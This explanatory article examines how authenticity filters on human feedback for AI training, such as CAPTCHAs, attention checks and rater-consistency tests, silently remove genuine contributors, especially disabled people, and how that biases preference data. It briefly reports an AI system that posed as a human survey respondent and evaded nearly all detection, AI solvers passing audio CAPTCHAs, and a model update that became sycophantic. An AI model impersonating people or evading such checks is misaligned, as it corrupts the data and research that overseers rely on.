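# Who is removed when human feedback for AI is filtered for authenticity

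## How human feedback reaches AI models and why it is filtered

Human feedback consists of the ratings, votes, survey answers and other judgements by people that developers use to train or evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it arrives over the internet from people the developer never meets, often for pay. Some comes from automated programs, from people who click through without reading, or from people who lie about who they are. Developers, survey companies and rating platforms therefore run authenticity filters, meaning any test that removes or discounts a contribution because it looks automated, fake or careless. These filters also remove some genuine people. Those at risk include disabled people who use assistive technology (screen readers, dictation, switches, magnifiers), people on shared or slow connections, and people whose behaviour or judgement is unusual.

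### The routes from person to model

Paid rating is the most direct route. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer stores the choice as preference data. Laboratories usually buy this data from specialist vendors. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes a typical contract as costing about $500,000 and covering several batches, with much of the early data wasted before the goals and methods are settled.

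Members of the public also vote without pay. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see two models' answers side by side and pick one or declare a tie. Arena uses the votes to rank the models publicly. According to Lambert, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling comparisons of this kind to companies.

Companies also collect ratings from chatbot users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings from ChatGPT to the training signal for a model update. It later said that this and other changes may together have made the model sycophantic, or too ready to please.

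Surveys affect models less directly, because the answers usually become written rules first. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) described a process for gathering the public's views and using them to train a language model. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had changed its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, based on input from over 1,000 people worldwide.

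Finally, developers train models on people's own words, including text from the web, recordings of speech, and example answers that people write on request.

A reward model usually connects preference data to the finished product. It is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for any answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes the standard method, which uses a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, on average, across the dataset. Each comparison adds one term to that average, so a comparison that a filter has deleted has no influence on the scores. The developer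 then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

### What a filter is and how it errs

An authenticity filter is a classifier with a threshold. It scores each contribution for suspicion and flags everything beyond a cut-off that its operator has chosen. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores visitors from 0 to 1 based on their behaviour and past activity, and a low score suggests a bot. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, set the cut-off at 0.7 in their own study, and 2.7% of participants fell below it. Raising such a cut-off catches more bots but eventually also flags more real people.

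The following counts are invented, for a filter that has judged 1,000 contributions.

| | Genuine | Fake or automated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 45 genuine contributions in the top row are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all 900 genuine contributions, or 5%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus this rate, here 95%. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the filter catches, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged contributions that are fake, 80 out of 125, or 64%.

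Precision depends on how many of the contributions are fake. If the same filter, which flags 5% of genuine contributions and catches 80% of fakes, runs on a pool with only 20 fakes in 1,000, it catches 16 fakes and flags 49 genuine contributions. Its precision drops to about 25%, meaning that about three out of four removals are mistakes. An operator who looks only at the number of flags cannot tell these situations apart.

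To measure a false positive rate, researchers need people they know to be genuine, and few studies have them. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) had 211 people take a survey in person and tried 12 AI-detection tests on them. A combination of the five best tests flagged 2.4% of these people (five individuals) and all the commercial AI agents that worked from simple instructions. Some of the other tests failed more than 16% of the humans. The 2.4% rate is probably slightly too low, since the researchers picked the five tests partly for their low failure rates among the same 211 people. Research assistants were also present during the survey, so the result is limited evidence of how often the tests would flag someone at home with a screen reader or a poor connection.

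### Where a person can be lost

A contribution passes through several filters before it reaches a model. First, when someone visits the site, a protection service such as Cloudflare may block their internet address if it associates the address with automated traffic, or the visitor may have to complete a CAPTCHA to show that they are human. Platforms then check eligibility by asking about age, country, language or occupation. Ng, Erdembileg and colleagues recommend in *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* that researchers conceal the eligibility criteria so that people cannot tailor their answers to them.

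Once the task begins, filters check how participants behave. Attention checks use questions with a prescribed answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", to detect people who are not reading. Software may also time responses and record keystrokes, mouse movements and attempts to paste text. Other checks target bots and AI-written text. A honeypot, for instance, is a question or instruction hidden from view on the page, so a reply to it suggests that a program has read the underlying text.

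More feedback is lost after people have finished giving it. An operator may compare each rater with the others and discount those who disagree too often, or use an anomaly test to flag people whose choices differ too much from those of earlier users. Automated rules also discard text or audio that appears to be of low quality.

These filters do not all catch the same people. In the study by Rilla and colleagues, 16 participants fell for a honeypot in white text, and only two of them also had a low reCAPTCHA score. Such a small overlap is a reason to use several tests, since a fake that passes one may fail another, but each additional test can also add mistakes of its own.

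Some people are missing because a rule deliberately excludes them, not because a filter produced a false positive. The psychologist Leib Litman investigated suspicious survey answers and found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and wanted to earn money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Calling them bots is factually wrong. But if the survey was open only to residents of the United States, removing them follows the rule, and any complaint is about the rule itself.

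The other explanation is that people give up. A person who meets a third puzzle or a page that will not load may close the window without being flagged by any filter. Rilla and colleagues warn that protective measures can increase dropout and bias the sample. In their study, 0.2% of participants failed to get past a CAPTCHA checkpoint, but these could include both bots and people who lost patience. If a genuine participant uses an AI tool to translate the instructions, whether removing them is a mistake depends on what the researchers allowed and how clearly they said so.

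### The case for filtering

The case for filtering is strong because fake responses can badly distort the data. Ng and colleagues cite one study in which only 197 of 1,281 respondents were real and the fake answers both created and masked statistical relationships.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, provides better evidence because it compares filters directly. It surveyed 11,114 US adults and applied three methods to the same answers. The simplest method used trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station, and flagged 18% of the sample. Before any filtering, 7% of respondents said "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, which almost no truthful person would do. Filtering with trap questions cut this share to 1%. It also reduced the average advantage of being the first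 answer listed from 7 percentage points to 3.

Filtering most benefited some of the groups it might seem to threaten. Insincere respondents tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look for such people, and their invented answers obscure the real ones. Without filtering, actual Hispanic respondents would have been misrepresented more than any other group. Filtering reduced the first-position advantage from 12 points to 5 among respondents who gave their ethnicity as Hispanic.

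The same experiment shows how a filter can fail. Automated prescreening by a commercial service flagged nearly half the sample, well over twice as many people as the trap questions did, but improved quality by a broadly similar amount. This hints that many of the extra people removed were worth keeping, although Mercer could not directly count the valid respondents among them. Matching respondents to a national file of registered voters did even worse. It removed 64% of the sample and raised the share of indiscriminate "yes" answers to 12%, largely because it discarded everyone who had declined to give a name and address, and those people were generally better respondents than those who agreed.

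In preference data, a rater can be human and still have no settled opinion to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, describes a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those raters also tended to judge content less harmful. A model may learn noise from such ratings if they are kept, but removing them changes what counts as harmful. Whether removing them improves the reward model is an open question.

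### AI-completed answers

Capable AI models have made filtering more urgent and older filters less effective. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) of an AI system that answered surveys while posing as a human. The system evaded nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers, at five cents each, would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election.

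Some survey researchers dispute how much follows from this. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is far easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time, and that Westwood tested only the first. PNAS rejected their reply, and two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. Their distinction is still sound, and Zhang and colleagues found that failure rates on some platforms were not far above those of verified humans.

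Westwood's result also matters for genuine respondents, because once AI systems reliably pass an attention check, most respondents who fail it are human. The check then does little to keep AI systems out, but it still removes people who misread a question or struggle with the page.

Rilla and colleagues describe a wider problem they call "LLM Pollution", after the large language models behind chatbots. Some participants use AI for part of a task, such as translating or polishing their wording, while others hand over the whole study to an AI agent. Expecting AI to be present can also change how people behave, even when nobody is using it. In a pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. At one point in the 2025 version of the paper, Rilla and colleagues write of "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions. In the published version,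 *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), they more cautiously treat copying and pasting as a sign of possible AI use. The caution is right, because people also paste answers that they have dictated or spell-checked in another program. Rilla and colleagues also warn that safeguards should not drive away genuine respondents, and that repeated misclassification may reduce people's trust in research.

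### Why the losses are silent

Silent exclusion is removal that neither the person removed nor the user of the data can see. A prescreening service normally turns people away before the survey starts, so they never give any answers. Mercer could study the people such a service would reject only because Pew let everyone take the survey and applied the filters afterwards. When people do answer, dataset publishers often delete the rejected answers and release only the cleaned file, so nobody outside can check the decisions.

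Reasons for removal seldom become public either. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the "most opaque part" of the modern training process after a model's initial training. Very few developers of open models release their full human preference data with an account of how they collected it, and laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private. Some of this secrecy is justified. Zhang and colleagues found that knowing the specific tests was particularly important for evading them, so they advise researchers to vary their tests. But a genuine person who is removed without an explanation cannot correct the error.

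Disability is harder to trace than most characteristics because few of those who run filters ask about it. Mercer reports flag rates by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and education, but not by disability. Even when a characteristic is recorded, a group's flag rate can mislead because it includes people who falsely claim to belong. Trap questions flagged self-described Hispanic respondents at a rate 22 percentage points higher than non-Hispanic White respondents, and Mercer attributes much of the gap to such impostors. Only a test on verified members of a group can show how often a filter wrongly flags them.

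## How unequal error rates shrink a group

A filter can make few mistakes overall and still shrink one group's share of the data. This happens when it wrongly removes members of that group more often than other people. If several filters in a row do this, the group's share shrinks further with each one.

### A group's share after filtering

Let p be a group's share of the genuine contributors before filtering, fA the false positive rate for the group, and fB the rate for everyone else. As a fraction of all the original contributors, p(1 − fA) are group members who pass and (1 − p)(1 − fB) are other people who pass. The group's share after filtering is therefore

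p(1 − fA) / [p(1 − fA) + (1 − p)(1 − fB)]

If the two rates are equal, they cancel out and the share stays at p, however many people the filter removes. If the rates differ, even a filter that removes few people can change the share.

The formula includes only genuine people, so unlike precision, it does not depend on the number of fakes. But impostors who claim to belong to the group can hide the loss in the data.

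In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 genuine contributors belong to the group, which might be disabled people. Four filters act one after another, and passing one does not change a person's chance of passing the next. Each filter wrongly removes 15% of the group members who reach it and 3% of everyone else.

| Filters passed | Group | Everyone else | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
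| 1 | 85 | 873 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 72 | 847 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 61 | 821 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 52 | 797 | 6.1% |

About 52% of the group and 89% of the others survive all four filters, so over the whole series fA is about 48% and fB about 11%. No single filter looks alarming, because each one wrongly removes about 4% of the genuine people who reach it and lowers the group's share by about one percentage point. Someone would have to follow the same people through all four filters to notice that nearly half the group has gone.

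### When the filters fail on the same people

Real filters are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, every test that records behaviour may flag a person whose screen reader produces unusual keystrokes.

At the other extreme, all four filters in the example remove the same people, so the last three have no further effect. The group keeps 85 members and its share falls only to 8.9%. Overlapping errors therefore shrink the group less than independent ones do.

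Errors concentrated in one part of a group are worse for the people in that part. Suppose that 30 of the 100 group members use a screen reader, and that each filter independently flags half of these 30 but nobody else in the group. Each filter applied alone still removes 15% of the original group. After all four filters, about 72 members remain, compared with 52 in the original example, but only about two of them use a screen reader, and there is a 14% chance that none do.

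Overlap also matters across platforms. If four separate platforms each use one of the filters and the errors are independent, only about one group member in 2,000 is shut out of all four. If the filters fail on the same people, 15% of the group is shut out. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this effect by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and four filters that fail on the same people would have a value of about 300.

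Bommasani and colleagues tested prediction systems on three datasets used in fairness research and found that training the systems on shared data reliably increased the overlap. Building the systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects. The researchers did not study authenticity filters, but platforms that buy the same detection service share the whole filter, which should produce more overlap than shared training data alone.

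### The effect on an average judgement

A smaller share for the group changes the overall result only if the group judges differently. Let S be 1 for people who pass the filters and 0 for those who do not, and let Y be the judgement, here 1 if a person prefers a certain answer and 0 otherwise. The average judgement among those who pass is E(SY) / P(S=1), where E means the average over all genuine contributors. Subtracting the average for everyone, E(Y), gives the change that filtering causes:

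Cov(S, Y) / P(S=1)

The covariance, Cov(S, Y), equals E(SY) − E(S)E(Y). It is negative if people who prefer the answer are less likely to pass, and zero if passing is unrelated to the judgement.

Suppose that 80% of the group and 40% of the others prefer the answer, and that within each set of people, passing the filters is unrelated to preference. The covariance between passing and preferring the answer is about −0.013. Dividing it by the 85% pass rate gives a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the average preference, from 44% to about 42.5%. Multiplying the group's loss of share (3.9 percentage points) by the gap in preference (0.4) gives the same result. The average changes this little even though the filters remove nearly half of a group that prefers the answer twice as often as the others do.

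The same identity is the starting point of Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, a study of what large but non-random samples can reveal about a population. Meng rewrites the error as a product of three terms:

ρ × √((1 − s) / s) × σ

Here s is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the judgements, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the judgement. The equation is exact however people came to be included, as long as their recorded answers are true. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for such samples, ρ is the only one of the three terms an analyst can control.

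The number of people does not appear in the equation, so collecting more feedback through the same filters does not reduce the error. In the example, ρ is about −0.07. With a million contributors in the same proportions, 849,000 would pass, and their average would still be 1.5 points too low. A random sample of about 1,000 people would typically be as accurate.

Far smaller correlations can sharply reduce accuracy when the data covers only a small part of the population. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a survey on the 2016 US presidential election and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applied the same equation to vaccination surveys.

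In the filtering example, the population is the people who came to contribute. Most of them pass the filter, which helps keep the error small. But these people may already differ from the public, and any error from recruitment can add to the filtering error or partly cancel it.

### Where the loss matters more

Shrinking a group changes the average more when a question concerns that group directly, because its members' opinions are then more likely to differ from other people's. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how disabled and non-disabled people in the United States rated the toxicity of social media comments. Disabled people gave ableist comments, meaning those that demean disabled people, a mean rating of 7.07, while non-disabled people gave them 6.01. For other comments, the mean ratings were almost the same, at 2.55 and 2.44.

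Even the larger of these gaps would shift the average in the example by only 0.04 points, because the group supplies a tenth of the ratings. The shift is larger if the group supplies more of them, as it might when a developer asks how well a chatbot works with a screen reader. If the group makes up half of the contributors, the same four filters cut its share from 50% to 37%, and the average drops from 60% to 55% with the preferences used above.

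Sometimes a group has a preference that others do not share. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated written descriptions of images. The two groups' ratings were correlated on every question, but the blind and low-vision raters tended to prefer longer descriptions, while the sighted raters' scores were unrelated to length. Sixteen people is a small sample, but a developer with only the sighted ratings would have had no reason to look for this difference.

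Filtering can also reverse a close majority. If 47% of the others in the example prefer the answer, instead of 40%, filtering reduces its overall support from 50.3% to 49.0%. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict would record the opposite result.

Rankings of AI models can be just as close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In historical data from Chatbot Arena, it was two votes out of 57,477. In both votes, one of the leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The margin was larger on MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully designed questions and expert raters, where changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Because they searched for the most damaging votes, their results do not show how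 often an ordinary filter would change a ranking.

The loss matters most for estimates about the group itself. Shrinking the group from 100 members to 52 raises the standard error of its 80% preference from 4 percentage points to about 5.5, assuming the remaining members are typical of the group. If they are not, the estimate is also biased, and having many contributors outside the group does not reduce that error.

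### Whether reweighting repairs the loss

Survey researchers routinely correct for missing groups by giving the remaining members more weight. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. In the example, each remaining group member counts as 10 / 6.15, or about 1.63 people, and everyone else counts as about 0.96. The weighted average is 44%, the same as before filtering.

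*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of reweighting on language models. The researchers simulated two equally common types of rater, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. They then deleted half of the more sensitive raters' labels at random and replaced them with copies of those that remained. Models trained on this data estimated the share of raters who would find a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on the full data. Without the copies, the estimates became worse as the two types differed more. For hate speech, a rarer label, the method helped only on tweets that divided the raters. The simulated conditions were also ideal for reweighting, since the researchers knew each rater's type and the deleted labels did not differ systematically from the remaining ones.

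Results on real preference data are less encouraging. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used conversations rated by 1,394 people to train versions of an eight-billion-parameter model. An AI judge compared the versions using principles written by a broadly representative group of Americans. Weighting the raters to resemble US adults produced a model that beat the unweighted one in 52% of comparisons, barely more than chance. A model trained only on a representative panel of 145 of the same raters beat it in 62%.

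This does not prove that selecting a panel is better than weighting. Sana and colleagues show mathematically that their weighting has the same training objective as the average over all the panels they could have drawn. They trained on only one panel, so its advantage may be partly due to who happened to be on it.

Reweighting also makes estimates less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, the loss is small, as the 849 remaining people give about the same precision as 828 equally weighted ones. But if only five group members had passed, each would count as 16 people, and the whole sample of 802 would be only as precise as about 330 equally weighted people. One careless answer among the five could then noticeably change the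 result. Weighting also doesn't make estimates for the group itself more precise, because in the example they still come from only 52 people.

*Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) lists three conditions for avoiding selection bias. Researchers must have measured everything connected with both inclusion and the answers, the sample must include every kind of person whose answers are distinct, and the mix of people in the sample must match the population. *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) develops this framework further. Reweighting can fix the mix, but only if the other two conditions already hold.

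They can hold even in a very lopsided sample. Mercer cites a survey of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. Its respondents were 93% male and only 1% were 65 or older, yet the adjusted results came close to the national vote. With 345,000 respondents, even 1% meant about 3,400 older people. The researchers also knew respondents' party identification, which strongly predicts how people vote.

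Filtered feedback often fails the first condition, because an operator who never asked about disability cannot calculate a weight for disabled people. Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely contain detailed information about raters, and the seven characteristics they used do not include disability. Weighting by age or education instead helps only to the extent that these are related to both disability and the judgement in question.

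Election surveys show how much error can remain after a sample is matched to the population. The Cooperative Election Study matched its 60,000 respondents to US adults on characteristics such as gender and race. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found that the matched sample still underestimated Trump's 2024 vote in every state. Before any adjustment for turnout, state samples of 85 to 4,222 people were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22. Weights that used the actual election result removed most of the error, but pollsters don't have that result before the election.

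If nobody in the group passes, the second condition fails. The formula for the weight then divides by zero, and no answers are left to weight more heavily. The earlier example comes close to this, since only two of the 30 screen-reader users remain.

The error is hardest to notice when the members who pass differ from those who are removed. Suppose the 52 who pass prefer the answer at a rate of 65% and the 48 who are removed at a rate of 96%, so that the rate for the whole group is still 80%. The unweighted average is now 41.5%. Reweighting raises it to 42.5%, still short of the true 44%, and the estimate for the group itself remains 15 points too low. If the remaining members are less favourable to the answer than people outside the group, giving them more weight can move the average further from the truth. Mercer cites a 2013 comparison in which weighting increased the error in 12 of 17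 online samples.

No one can tell from the filtered data which of these cases applies. As Meng points out, everyone in a sample has been included, so the sample contains no direct information about how inclusion relates to the answers. Pollsters can learn about this relationship from past elections. Chooi used the error from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates of Trump's vote, and the typical error fell from 13 percentage points to 5. A rating platform has no election result to check against, so it can make a similar correction only if it has kept some of the answers its filters rejected.

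## CAPTCHAs and disabled users

A CAPTCHA is a test that people should pass easily and programs should fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Sites usually show it before the task begins, so a person who cannot pass never gives an answer.

Most CAPTCHAs test one ability, such as reading distorted letters, as a proxy for being human, so a person who lacks that ability gets the same result as a bot.

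### What each kind demands

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops technical standards for the web. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note, describes the barriers that different CAPTCHAs create. It relies on expert observation and earlier research and contains few measurements of its own. Most of the following table draws on it.

| Type | What the person must do | Who may find it hard or impossible |
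|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Read warped letters and type them | Blind people; people with low vision, dyslexia or other learning disabilities |
| Image grid | Pick the pictures that show a given object | Blind people; people with low vision or a visual processing disorder |
| Audio transcription | Type the letters, digits or words in a noisy recording | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people; people with an auditory processing disorder or a cognitive disability |
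| Audio task with a rule | Count certain sounds, or add up spoken numbers | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people; for sums, people with dyscalculia (difficulty with arithmetic) |
| Slider or drag puzzle | Move a piece to an exact position | People with motor impairments; blind people |
| Invisible risk score | Nothing extra | Possibly people whose browsing or typing looks unusual |

Websites normally make pictures accessible by attaching a text description, which a screen reader reads aloud. A CAPTCHA image cannot have such a description, because it would also give bots the answer. W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore allow a site to leave the puzzle's content undescribed if it labels the puzzle as a CAPTCHA and offers an alternative that uses a different sense.

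The alternative to a visual CAPTCHA is nearly always audio, which someone who is both deaf and blind cannot use. A Braille display does not help, because it shows text and neither version of the puzzle provides any. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from summer 2026, 115 of 1,780 respondents (6.5%) said they were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing, though some of them may hear well enough to use audio.

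Sliders and drag puzzles don't depend on language, but they require a steady hand. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), a paper that proposes recognising people by their body heat, lists several designs that require users to click, drag or trace a path, and notes that these are difficult for people with motor impairments. Someone who operates a computer with a keyboard or a switch may be unable to complete a drag puzzle unless the designer has provided another way to move the piece. Image grids can cause similar trouble because they require several accurate clicks.

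For people with cognitive disabilities, the difficulty of a CAPTCHA depends on the type of puzzle. W3C recommends offering several types, so that a person who cannot do arithmetic can ask for something else. It also argues that any test people are expected to fail a few times is a barrier for those with an anxiety disorder. Researchers have done little to measure these effects. The experiments below all concern sight, so the entries for motor and cognitive impairments are based mainly on expert judgement.

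WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, based on 1,539 responses from December 2023 and January 2024, asked screen reader users to choose their three most problematic items from a list of twelve. CAPTCHAs came first by a clear margin, ahead of menus that behave unexpectedly and links that make no sense. Disabled respondents were twice as likely to choose them as non-disabled ones. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about accessibility may have been more likely to respond. The ranking also measures frustration rather than how often people fail. The 2026 survey did not publish a new ranking.

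### Why a screen reader talks over the audio

Audio CAPTCHAs are supposed to be the accessible option, but they clash with the software that blind people use. A screen reader speaks the contents of the page, and its user moves from one element to the next with the keyboard. Both the screen reader and the challenge then compete for the same pair of ears. Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, and Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Blind and Human*, explain how the problem arises:

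1. The user finds the play button and presses it. The recording starts.
2. The answer belongs in a separate text box, so the user moves there. The screen reader announces the box and drowns out the first characters of the recording.
3. The user types a character. The screen reader speaks it aloud, just as the recording reaches the next one.
4. A user who waits until the end before typing avoids this, but has to remember the whole sequence.
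5. To hear a missed character again, the user must leave the box, go back to the play button and start over.

A sighted person can look at a picture for as long as necessary and type while looking, but an audio challenge doesn't pause while the user works it out. W3C adds that many sites do not offer a reliable replay button and play a new challenge instead, so the user loses whatever they had worked out.

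Some testers got round the problem by writing down the characters on Braille notetakers as they listened, according to a 2009 article in the Braille Monitor, the magazine of the US National Federation of the Blind. The article points out that few people have that option.

### Experiments with blind and low-vision people

Bigham and Cavender collected ten types of audio CAPTCHA from sites such as Google, Facebook and PayPal, and tested them remotely on 89 blind and 73 sighted people. Blind participants solved 43% on the first try and sighted participants solved 39%, so the recordings were hard for both groups. But sighted people would normally use visual CAPTCHAs, an easier option that blind people did not have, and the sighted participants solved nearly 80% of them.

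Blind participants also took much longer, averaging 51 seconds on an audio challenge compared with 23 seconds for sighted participants. Since both groups heard the same kinds of recording, much of the difference probably comes from having to operate the page by ear. Sighted participants took only 10 seconds on a visual challenge, so a blind rater who is paid per task does an extra 41 seconds of unpaid work for each audio challenge.

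Sites usually allow several attempts, but second and third attempts rarely helped, and many challenges remained unsolved after three. By comparison, if every attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, about 81% of people would pass within three. Bigham and Cavender also mention a programming class in which none of the 15 blind high-school students could solve the audio CAPTCHA that the course required.

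They then changed the controls but kept the same recordings. In their redesign, the user stays in the text box and presses the full stop to play or pause, the comma to go back one second and the slash to skip forward. Blind participants' first-try success rate rose from 42.9% to 68.5%, and their average number of attempts fell from 2.2 to 1.6. The original controls therefore caused a large part of the failures. The change doesn't help bots, which can already replay a recording any number of times.

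The formula for a group's share after filtering shows how much such rates could reduce blind people's share of a pool of raters. Suppose that blind people make up 10% of the genuine visitors to a site that allows one attempt, and that everyone else passes a visual CAPTCHA 80% of the time. Blind people's share would fall to 5.6% with the original controls, but only to 8.7% with the redesigned ones.

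Fanelle and colleagues tested four new CAPTCHA designs and an imitation of the standard one on 67 visually impaired people, nearly all of whom used a screen reader. Most lived in the United States or India. In the standard version, people had to type a string of letters and digits. One new design, Pauses, kept this task but left two seconds between characters. In the other three, people had to give a single number: the result of a spoken sum (Math), how often a certain character occurred (Character), or how many sounds belonged to a category such as birds (Categories).

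Participants solved 42.9% of the standard challenges. With the new designs, they solved 89.2% for Math, 86.9% for Character, 76.2% for Pauses and 70.3% for Categories. The new designs were also faster, taking 31 to 35 seconds on average compared with 54 for the standard challenges. Each person attended up to three sessions, a week apart, and participants became quicker and more accurate with practice.

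The figure for the standard design is less certain than the others because it comes from only three recordings, one per session. Participants solved one of these 17% of the time, so a different set of three could have given quite a different average. About half the participants also dropped out after the first session. Still, all four other designs beat the standard one by large and statistically significant margins.

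Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant solved every challenge, and another solved only 46%. Slowing the recordings down made the voices deeper, and people with hearing problems struggled with them. A design that works for most blind people can therefore still exclude those who also have some hearing loss.

Making the recordings clearer also made some of them easier for software to transcribe. Fanelle and colleagues ran the challenges through commercial speech-recognition software, which correctly transcribed six of the nine Pauses recordings, two of the nine Math recordings, one of the nine Character recordings and none of the three standard ones. However, a program that guesses at random would pass the Character test about 9% of the time. The researchers concluded that their designs were suitable for low-risk uses such as comment forms.

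Visual puzzles are also harder for people with partial sight. *ThermoCAPTCHA* compared its system with Google's reCAPTCHA in a study of 50 volunteers, 20 of them visually impaired. Participants without a visual impairment got 82.5% of their reCAPTCHA attempts right, while visually impaired participants got 70.6% right with glasses and 48.4% without. These visually impaired participants could see well enough to attempt the puzzles, so the results don't cover blind people, who cannot solve picture puzzles at all.

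The same participants got at least 95% of attempts right with the heat-based test, which requires no reading, listening or dragging. But the test needs a thermal camera, and the cheapest ones for phones cost about $38. A user without one would get an ordinary CAPTCHA instead.

### The 2026 audio studies

AI models can now solve many audio challenges, which weakens the argument for requiring people to solve them. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested seven existing designs on 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. They report a first-attempt success rate of 61.9%, while two kinds of AI solver averaged about 42% and 50%.

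Three people tried each recording, and the researchers kept only the result of whoever needed the most attempts. The 61.9% human success rate is therefore the share of recordings that all three people solved on the first attempt, averaged over the seven designs. If people succeeded independently and were equally good at each design, an individual's success rate would be about 83%. The published figures understate how far humans were ahead of the AI solvers.

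This was not true of Google's audio challenge. All three people passed first time on only 23% of recordings, which by the same calculation means an individual would pass about 62% of the time. The AI models solved between 70% and 97%, so a site that relied on this challenge would turn away a larger share of the people than of the AI solvers.

Ding and colleagues did not report results separately for blind and sighted participants, so even the 83% cannot serve as an estimate for blind people. Their own design was more promising. It plays a clear phrase and asks the listener to find the same phrase among clips of speech reduced to a few pure tones. Every participant passed on the first attempt and every AI solver failed, although nobody had yet trained a model specifically on such speech.

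*When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that accept the answer most people give, even when it is physically wrong. In one, Yingchen, the user counts sounds. A sound interrupted by a silence of up to 2.5 milliseconds counts as one because most people do not notice the break, and a very faint sound counts as none. In the other, Hipi, the user judges whether each of four sounds seems to rise, fall, have no clear trend or be noise.

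People passed Yingchen 90% of the time and Hipi 78% of the time, while the best AI results were 17% and 19%. When users had to pass both, people succeeded 76% of the time and AI solvers at most 3%. Taking both tests took people a median of 82 seconds.

These results do not show that the tests work for blind people. The participants were 50 native English speakers from an online panel, and Bao and colleagues report their age, gender, country and race but not their sight or any disability. The study also did not examine whether a screen reader would interrupt the sounds. With only 50 people, the pass rate for Hipi could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%.

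The approach also creates a new kind of false positive. A person with unusually sharp hearing could fail by noticing a gap that most people miss, and someone with hearing loss might fail by missing a sound that others hear. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would reject such listeners and that the pass rates may not apply to groups with different hearing.

Their study is also useful because it included new versions of all five designs from Fanelle and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of challenges that people solved.

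| Design | Fanelle and colleagues: 67 visually impaired people | Bao and colleagues: 50 people, sight not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.9% | 18% |
| Pauses | 76.2% | 94% |
| Character | 86.9% | 84% |
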